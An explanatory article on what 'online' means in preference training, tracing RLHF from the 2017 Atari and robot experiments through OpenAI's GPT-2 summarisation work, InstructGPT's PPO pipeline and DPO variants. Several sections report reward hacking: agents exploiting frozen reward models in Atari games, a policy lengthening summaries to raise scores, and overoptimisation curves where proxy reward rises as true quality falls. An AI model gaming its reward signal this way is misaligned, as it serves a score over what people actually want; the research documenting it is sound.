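# From offline preference data to iterated and online DPO, and what the original RLHF pipeline meant by "online"

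## What "online" can mean when a model is trained on preferences

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. It usually follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to human judgments and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The original pipeline used the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this second step. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a later and simpler form that trains the language model on the judgments with a classification loss and needs no separate scoring model.

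Loosely, an offline procedure trains on a dataset that existed before training began, while an online one keeps producing data as the model changes. But preference training uses several kinds of data, and a procedure can renew one kind without renewing another. Much the same algorithm can therefore be called online or offline. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) calls the standard pipeline "canonical online RLHF", whereas Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write of "offline PPO" when the scoring model stays fixed.

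### Prompts, pairs and policies

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is the text it produces. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or a model standing in for one. For example, if the prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old, the judge might prefer a response that explains that the Moon pulls on the sea over one that describes the gradient of a gravitational field. Developers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes, people often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options.

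Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that selects an action in each situation. The term fits because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the description that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, give, the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

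π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens, and π is the policy. Most of the methods that matter here evaluate only the finished response, so we can treat the policy as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. Every training update changes that distribution. After a thousand updates, the policy may give high probability to responses it would almost never have written at the start.

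Developers usually keep a second, frozen language model, called the reference policy, alongside the policy being trained. The reference policy is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and training penalises the policy for moving away from it.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: start from the supervised model and add a layer on top that outputs one score. Training it requires some link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which the dataset records. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model:

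P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P(A beats B) is the probability that the judge picks A. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

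Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. The loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores towards the right order.

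Only differences in reward matter in this model. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The model also assumes that one scale can order all the responses. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, object that real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. People also sometimes press the wrong button even when the better option is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

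### The objective with a KL penalty

Given a reward model, the standard objective for the policy is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y sampled from the policy π itself, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), again over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as π favours responses that π_ref gives little probability. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

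The smaller β is, the more strongly the best policy under this objective favors responses with higher rewards. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. With β = 1, the better response gets about 73%. With β = 0.2 it gets over 99%, and with β = 5 only about 55%.

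Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the responses, whereas a policy that only maximised reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. It also keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Otherwise the policy can overoptimise, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

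Most of the confusion about "online" arises because the reward model's loss and the policy's objective average over different responses. The loss uses pairs from a stored dataset, while the objective uses responses from the current policy, which changes with every update. Even if the two sets of responses matched at the start, they would diverge during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this a distribution shift. They distinguish an initial gap, present when another model wrote the stored responses, from one that develops gradually as training changes the policy.

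### The reinforcement learning vocabulary

People often conflate two distinctions from reinforcement learning, online versus offline and on-policy versus off-policy. An online learner keeps interacting with its environment as it learns, whereas an offline learner learns from a fixed record of past interactions. Learning is on-policy if the data come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from anything else, including earlier versions of the same policy.

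A robot learning to walk is online and on-policy if it takes some steps, learns from them, discards the data and walks again. If it keeps walking but also trains on last month's logs, it is still online but partly off-policy. A robot that trains only on logs is offline. It is also off-policy, even if it produced the logs itself, because the first update slightly changes how it walks. Guo and colleagues likewise point out that responses sampled from a starting language model become off-policy as soon as training changes the model.

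The terms "online" and "offline" are awkward to apply to language models because a response produces no feedback until someone or something judges it, whereas a robot gets feedback directly from its physical surroundings. The judge therefore acts as the environment, and whether a procedure is online depends on who or what counts as the judge. RLHF is online throughout its reinforcement learning stage if a reward model's scores count as feedback from the environment, but it may not be if only human judgments count. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges both readings and adopts the one that includes reward models. It also stresses that whether training is online is separate from the choice of algorithm, so DPO becomes an online method once an evaluator can compare newly generated responses.

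### Four separate questions

It is clearer to drop the single word for a moment and ask four things about any procedure.

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy. Guo and colleagues apply the term only if the current policy wrote both responses in a pair, but some methods mix sources. Rosset and colleagues, for instance, compare samples from their policy with responses by GPT-4, a stronger model, and concede in a footnote that "on-policy" is then not strictly accurate. Zhao and colleagues observe that outside data can expose a model to behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself, while its own samples let training correct it in the situations it actually reaches.

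Labels can also be fresh, meaning that a judge gives them during training to newly sampled responses. The judge can be a person, a reward model or another language model. A person's judgment adds new evidence about what people want, while a reward model extrapolates from earlier judgments. A language model prompted to annotate applies written instructions and whatever its own training taught it about quality. The choice of judge depends largely on cost. Dong and colleagues say online human feedback is usually infeasible for open-source groups with limited resources, so they train a preference model to stand in for it.

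Collecting fresh labels does not necessarily mean retraining the reward model. A frozen reward model keeps its mistakes for the whole run. If it was trained on an older policy's responses, it has to score text increasingly unlike its training data as the current policy changes. Retraining it on newly labelled responses from the current policy adds that kind of text to its training data. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, but some versions use an outside reward model to label the pairs, and whether to retrain that model can then matter too.

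How closely the training data reflects the current policy is a matter of degree, and depends on how many updates pass before developers collect new data. Rosset and colleagues distinguish purely on-policy learning from what they call batched on-policy learning. Purely on-policy learning samples from the latest policy, updates at once and never reuses the data. In the batched case, developers collect about a whole dataset's worth of samples and may train on it for several passes before sampling again. Offline training is the extreme case, in which they never collect new data. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), which deals with written feedback rather than preference pairs, treats the number of updates between rounds as an adjustable setting that runs from fully online to "semi-online" training. Developers can also renew the responses, labels and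 reward model on separate schedules.

### On-policy responses, offline human labels

PPO with a frozen reward model is online in one sense and offline in another. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and freeze it. The policy then writes new responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy. This is online in that the responses are on-policy and the scores are fresh. With respect to human judgments, it is as offline as training on a fixed dataset, because nobody has to look at the new responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the prompt dataset for this stage as "without any human labels".

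In the tides example, suppose people consistently preferred plain explanations to technical ones, and the reward model learned to reward short words. During PPO, the policy starts to write cheerful, simple responses that explain nothing. The comparisons included no responses like these, so the reward model extrapolates and may score them highly. Sampling more responses produces more of these high scores. A person would spot the problem at once, but the procedure has no step where a person could report it.

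In the opposite combination, people could label pairs throughout training while another model wrote all the responses, so the labels would be fresh but the responses off-policy. Gao and colleagues describe online feedback on off-policy data as relatively rare.

The table below answers the four questions for five procedures, each in its standard form. In the 2017 system, Christiano and colleagues trained controllers for video games and simulated robots, so the "responses" are short clips of behaviour. This system has no reference policy. Iterated DPO repeats DPO over a few large rounds, each on pairs from the latest policy, while online DPO samples and labels new pairs at every update or every few updates. Variants can differ from the table in individual cells. For example, Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new human comparisons on the current best policy and train a new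 reward model. Xiong and colleagues keep the initial model as the reference policy through every round of iterated DPO, while some other versions replace it with the policy from the previous round.

| Procedure | Do responses come from the current policy? | Who labels during training? | Does the reward model change? | Updates between renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 system | Yes | People compare clips; the reward model scores all behaviour | Yes, continuously | Few for behaviour; human labels arrive throughout, on their own schedule |
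| PPO with a frozen reward model | Yes | The reward model only | No | One batch for responses and scores; human labels never renewed |
| Offline DPO | No | Nobody; all labels predate training | No separate reward model | No renewal |
| Iterated DPO | Yes at the start of a round, less so by its end | Usually a reward model or another language model; sometimes people | Usually frozen, where one gives the labels | A whole round |
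| Online DPO | Yes | Another language model or a reward model | Usually frozen, where one gives the labels | One or a few |

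## Collecting human judgments while the model learns, 2017–2019

Before anyone trained language models this way, researchers had people judge the behaviour of agents (programs that act in a game or simulated world). *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent fits a model to these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked an expert only to rank each new demonstration against the best so far, and needed a couple of dozen rankings on two test problems. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short ones, though their expert was a computer program. Christiano and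 colleagues took their basic loop from Akrour and colleagues and their way of asking questions from Wilson and colleagues, and made both work with deep neural networks on Atari video games and simulated robots.

### Three processes running at once

The 2017 system uses three processes to train two kinds of neural network, a policy and a reward model. In one, the policy plays, the reward model scores its play, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. In another, the system takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or marks the two as impossible to compare. In the third, supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

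The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps playing while a person compares clips, and it receives new versions of the reward model as training produces them. This made the method practical. In some earlier systems the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which is impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours of play to learn. Here, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which a reward function seems hard to write by hand.

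The drawback is that the policy and the reward model each learn from something the other keeps changing. The policy optimises a reward that shifts whenever the reward model is updated, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that had worked with changing rewards before. The reward model, in turn, has to fit the policy's new behaviour, so on Atari they trained it on only the latest 3,000 labels to keep old comparisons from outweighing new ones. They also trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

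Labels arrive throughout training, but at a falling rate. Each run starts with comparisons of clips from an untrained policy that acts at random: a quarter of all the comparisons on the robotics tasks, and 500 on Atari. After T frames of an Atari game, the rate of labelling is then roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

The rate has halved by 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth by 45 million. The robotics tasks use the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. The schedule collects many labels early because a policy that trains on a bad reward model at the start may learn something it never unlearns, but labeling continues because the policy keeps reaching new situations. Human contractors followed the schedule only approximately. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the contractors' uneven pace sometimes concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations, and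 that this is one reason human labels often did slightly worse than simulated ones.

### Stopping the labels early

To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. In the "no online queries" version, they collected every comparison at the beginning of training. The labels were synthetic, produced by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. The ablations used 700 labels on each robotics task and 5,500 on each Atari game, except that the Atari version without online queries used 5,000.

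This version performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score any, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that the policy visits different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. A paddle that moves at random loses far more points than it wins, which is probably why the reward model learned that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. The synthetic judge made no mistakes, so the problem was the selection of clips it compared, not careless labelling.

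Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a frozen reward model under much more favorable conditions. They first trained agents on nine games, using demonstrations by an expert player and labels that arrived throughout training, 6,800 of them on the full schedule. Then they took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, even though its reward model had already learned from clips of competent play. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward model's score climbed while the true game score collapsed.

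Continued labelling during training tends to correct loopholes in the reward model. Once the agent exploits a loophole often enough, the behaviour appears in the clips, the annotator prefers clips without it, and the next update of the reward model lowers its score. Ibarz and colleagues also saw temporary drops in performance during online training, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. Presumably the second agent found loopholes that the first had not exposed. The other six games showed no such collapse, so freezing a reward model risks this failure but does not always cause it.

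*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites both experiments and defines online training of the reward model as training it in parallel with the agent. By this definition, training is online if a user can still correct the reward model while the agent learns.

### The same loop on a language model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They worked at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Two of their four tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a particular style, either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

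Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best one. Showing four responses makes better use of the time a labeller spends reading the prompt than showing two. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley-Terry model from two responses to four. The probability that a labeller picks a response is e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Under this model, a labeller picks a response that scores one point above three equally scored others about 48% of the time. PPO then trained the policy, with the original language model as the reference policy.

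To keep the reward model up to date as PPO changed the policy, Ziegler and colleagues had people go on labelling responses from the current policy during their online runs. PPO ran for 2 million episodes, where an episode is one prompt and one sampled response. Before episode n, the system had to have received

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before PPO starts and N is the total. If too few had come in, training paused until the labellers caught up. Suppose that N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000. The schedule then calls for about 31,900 labels a quarter of the way through and 47,500 at the halfway point. Three quarters of the new labels arrive in the first half of training, and the rate falls steadily to zero by the end.

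The team trained the reward model once before PPO began and retrained it 19 times afterwards. They spaced these updates evenly by number of labels, so the retrainings also clustered early in the run. Each time, they restarted from the original language model with a new output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Even so, people supplied at most 60,000 judgments in a run of 2 million episodes, and the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest.

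Offline collection is the limiting case of the formula, in which N equals N₀. People label only responses from the original model, and the policy then trains by PPO against a frozen reward model. Many later papers would call this setup online RLHF. The 2019 comparison of online and offline was therefore between two forms of PPO training, one with human labels collected during training and one without.

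### What live labels were worth

On the style tasks, online labels made no visible difference. Ziegler and colleagues compared models on 1,024 passages at a time, using the majority verdict of three labellers. A model trained on 5,000 offline labels and one trained on 5,000 online labels split the sentiment comparisons 50–50. On descriptiveness, the online model won 52% to 48%. Raising the number of offline labels from 5,000 to 20,000 also barely helped, so better data of any kind probably had little room to improve results on these tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect how little data the style tasks need, and cite earlier evidence that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

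Summarisation favoured online collection, though the paper is inconsistent about the margin. Its introduction reports that labellers preferred the online model on TL;DR 71% of the time, while its table of human evaluations gives 64%. The table is the better source, since it comes with the number of articles and the voting rule. It also shows how the online model with 60,000 labels fared against other models and against two simple standards:

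| Compared with | Online model's win rate, TL;DR | Online model's win rate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| Model with 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |
| Model with 15,000 online labels | 79% | 47% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |

With 1,024 articles, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because training with human labellers was too expensive to repeat many times. On TL;DR, the model with 30,000 labels beat the one with 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Halving the data is unlikely to have improved the model, and whatever produced that gap could also have produced much of the gap between online and offline.

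The paper makes a similar point about its automatic ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. At 60,000 labels, the online model led by about three points on CNN/Daily Mail and a tenth of a point on TL;DR. According to a footnote, runs vary considerably and the three-point gap may be "largely noise".

I would still bet that online collection has a real advantage here, since both datasets and the Atari experiments lean that way, but the size of the advantage is hard to judge from the 2019 numbers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post announcing the work, overstates those results when it says flatly that the offline strategy "performed poorly". Larger comparisons of online and offline training followed in 2024.

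The experiment also did not compare live labels with offline labels that people had given slowly and carefully, although having time to check labels is one of the main attractions of working offline. The team initially believed online collection would be crucial, so they built a labelling process with very fast turnaround and used it for the offline experiments as well.

### A model that learned to copy

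The last two rows of the table show that labellers overwhelmingly preferred the online model's summaries to those that people had written, but liked the first three sentences of the source text even better. The model had learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail, though it was good at skipping greetings and other useless openings.

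A sentence copied from an article usually remains true. When the authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 of the copying model's TL;DR summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the original language model. The labellers' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to the reference summaries, which the authors considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that some labellers were using copying as a shortcut, because checking whether a summary is copied takes much less time than checking whether it is good.

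Live labels could not fix this because they correct a reward model that disagrees with the labellers, and here the labellers were rewarding the wrong thing. Most of the Atari experiments had avoided the problem by using a program as the judge. Agreement between human judges was low. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, two authors agreed about 61% of the time, while an author and a hired labeller agreed only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 25% for random choice. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalise the copying because online collection had made quality control harder.

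### Three complaints and a compromise

Quality control was one of the OpenAI team's three complaints about collecting labels online. The team said labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers might already have gone into the reward model. The team often noticed a decline in quality only after a run had finished.

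The changing policy also undermined Scale's checks on its workers, which mixed in questions with known answers, built from the original model's responses. These looked just like the real questions at the start of training, but as the policy changed, workers could in principle tell them apart. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and these drifted during training as labellers got used to the new responses. Knox and Stone had guessed ten years earlier that a trainer's standards would be a "moving target" of this sort, rising as the agent improved.

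The other complaints were about engineering. Interleaving data collection, reward modelling and PPO required a complicated distributed system, in which a bug in any part broke the whole run. It was also hard to debug one part while the others were running, so the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find a fault and then switch back.

In one run, left unattended while the researchers slept, a bug from a code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward low-rated text that still read as natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers later suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull.

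As a compromise, they proposed collecting labels in batches. Developers would gather labels on the original model's responses, train a reward model, freeze it and run PPO to completion. They would then repeat the process with labels on the new policy's responses. Labels could take days to come back, which left time to check them, and developers could build and debug each component separately. Human data is scarce enough that retraining the reward model from scratch on all the labels takes little compute. The pipeline that followed adopted this separation into stages.

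The paper cites as a precedent *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), in which Li, Miller and colleagues trained a question-answering bot on a teacher's feedback. They compared frequent small updates with a slower scheme, in which the bot answered a whole dataset of questions, trained on the feedback until it stopped improving, and then started on a new batch. Their methods were robust to the choice of batch size, and large batches were easier to organise with real people.

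The precedent supports only part of the proposal. Li and colleagues' bot chose from a list of candidate answers and learned directly from the teacher's feedback, without a reward model. With large batches, it trained on somewhat outdated answers, but it had no frozen reward model to exploit. In Ziegler and colleagues' batched scheme, the policy trains against a frozen reward model for a whole round, and people don't see any loophole it finds until they label the next batch.

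## The three-step pipeline and what PPO kept online

OpenAI's next summarisation project collected its labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had proposed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that they "transition entirely to the offline setting", meaning that they alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining their models on all the labels collected so far. Only the human labelling was offline; the policies still trained with PPO on summaries they had just generated.

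The procedure had three steps, which could be repeated: labelling pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, reward modelling and PPO. New labellers went through paid training, discussed difficult cases in a shared chat room and got regular feedback. The researchers dismissed the weakest. On a test set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%.

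Labellers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. But Stiennon and colleagues also used much larger models than the 2019 team and trained their labellers far more carefully, so their results do not show that labels collected offline are better than live ones.

### What the batches contained

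The project did not run the three steps as clean rounds. In an appendix, the researchers say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. They trained four successive versions of the reward model, each on every label they had so far. The appendix lists the number of labels by the source of the two summaries, and adding these up shows how the mixture changed:

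| Version of the reward model | Comparisons in its training data | Comparisons with at least one summary from a PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 |
| Second | 41,914 | 0 |
| Third | 47,145 | 2,599 (6%) |
| Fourth, used for the final policies | 64,709 | 14,680 (23%) |

The other summaries came from supervised models, from the people who wrote the Reddit posts, and from best-of-n sampling, in which a supervised model writes n summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

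So the final reward model learned from some PPO output, but none of it came from the final policies. Most came from two policies that were trained against the third reward model and reached KL divergences of 9.4 and 19.0 from the supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at 18.0, so labellers had already judged summaries from a policy about as far from the supervised model. This probably helped the final reward model stay accurate, although two policies can be equally far from the supervised model in different directions.

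### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the pipeline to general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to do what users ask, and called the result InstructGPT. They started with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by labellers, then trained a reward model, and then optimised the policy against it with PPO. They say the last two steps "can be iterated continuously", but in practice most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies.

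The three steps used separate datasets. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, reward modelling about 33,000 and PPO about 31,000. For each reward-modelling prompt, a labeller ranked 4 to 9 responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The PPO prompts all came from customers using an earlier version of InstructGPT and had no human labels.

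A single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses of every policy, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. Larger reward models were less stable in training and would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller ones led to equally strong policies.

### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and counted it among "online policy gradient methods" (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of behaviour from the current policy and making several updates on that batch. When applied to language models, it needs four models at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a value model, which predicts how much reward is still to come (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models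 Part I*, 2023).

A step starts with sampling. In InstructGPT's case, the policy wrote responses to 512 prompts. The frozen reward model then gave each finished response a score, from which the training code subtracted the KL penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Suppose the policy generates an explanation of the tides and the reward model scores it 2.0. If the policy assigns this response about three million times the probability that the reference policy does, the logarithm of the ratio is 15. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 then gives a penalty of 0.3 and a total of 1.7. The code applies the penalty token by token but adds the reward model's score only at the end.

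PPO next works out whether the response did better than expected. If the value model had predicted a total of 1.2, the response beat the prediction by 0.5, and training should make it more likely. This difference is called the advantage. A response contains many tokens, though, and they do not all deserve equal credit. PPO therefore compares the value model's predictions before and after each token:

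δₜ = rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

Here V is the value model's prediction and rₜ is any reward or penalty received at token t. The advantage of a token is its own δ plus the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the value model's prediction immediately after each token, which makes it steady but biased if the value model is wrong. With λ = 1, it uses the total reward the response received, which is unbiased but noisy. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a prediction error ten tokens later still gets about 60% of its full weight.

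The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within limits. For each token, PPO computes the ratio between its probability under the policy now and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the value in InstructGPT, a token that had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage is no longer pushed up once it reaches 12%. If its advantage is negative, it is no longer pushed down once it reaches 8%. Taking the minimum removes the effect of the clip when an earlier update has moved a token the wrong way. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has fallen from 10% to 5%, the next update can still raise it.

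These limits let PPO make several updates on one batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. After the updates, the code discards the batch, and the new policy generates new responses.

Because of this reuse, PPO's data is slightly stale. InstructGPT's training code split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and made one update on each. Only the first update used responses from exactly the current policy, and by the eighth, the policy had changed seven times since generating them. Stiennon and colleagues went through each batch four times, so their data was staler. But a run of InstructGPT's length, 256,000 responses, has about 500 batches and 4,000 updates, so responses were never out of date by more than a tiny fraction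 of the run, and the training was on-policy for practical purposes.

### Which parts were online

PPO-based RLHF generated responses and scored them automatically online, but its human judgments and reward model were offline. InstructGPT used each of its 31,000 PPO prompts about eight times, generating and scoring new responses each time, while the reward model and the reference policy stayed fixed.

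The value model changed throughout, but it learned to predict the reward model's scores, so it added no new information about what people wanted. The main InstructGPT models were also trained on ordinary pretraining text during PPO, to limit how much PPO reduced performance on standard language benchmarks. That text was neither new nor written by the policy.

Between runs, labellers did compare outputs from PPO policies, which renewed the human data to a small extent over the whole project. Deliberately repeating the pipeline, with new human labels in each round, renews the data more.

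PPO still differs greatly from training on a fixed set of pairs. The policy can generate a response that no labeller has seen, get a score for it immediately and learn from the result. Learning the right thing depends on the score, so the method assumes that a reward model fitted to one collection of responses stays accurate on whatever responses the policy generates during PPO.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. The models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. This is good evidence that the reward models generalise to other people, but the responses came from the same mixture of policies, so held-out comparisons like these don't establish whether a reward model will be accurate on responses from a new policy.

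The KL penalty is supposed to protect the assumption by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, which resembles the supervised models that wrote most of the labelled responses. But the policy can still move far from the reference. Their smaller final policy ended at a KL divergence of 18, which means that it typically gives its own summaries e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times the probability that the reference policy would. Over a summary of 48 tokens, the longest allowed, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token. The reference policy would therefore almost never write the whole summary, even though each word looks like something it might have written. The penalty also measures only distance from the reference policy, not whether the reward model is right about such a summary.

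### When the reward model stops being right

Stiennon and colleagues tested how optimising harder against a reward model affects the quality of summaries. They trained policies with PPO against the third version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty coefficient β, and had labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved when the penalty was strong and optimisation was light. As the penalty weakened, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and then their preference for them declined. At the weakest penalties, where one policy reached a KL divergence of 250, higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

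One weakness they found in the final reward models shows how this can happen. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the larger reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model can raise its score by adding words. The trained policies did write longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered labellers' preference for them over the human-written summaries by about five percentage points.

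Mapping such a curve with human labels is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the frozen proxies, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and could check the gold score as often as they liked.

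The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. For PPO, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

R = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

R is the improvement over the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The improvement peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at about 148. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their curves turned down later and less steeply. For best-of-n sampling, the term b × log d becomes b × d. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

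More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially.

Random errors in the reward model can explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring responses would partly select for favorable errors. Under fairly mild assumptions, the true score would still rise, only more slowly, so a fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The researchers had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting produce very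 long answers where short ones would have been better.

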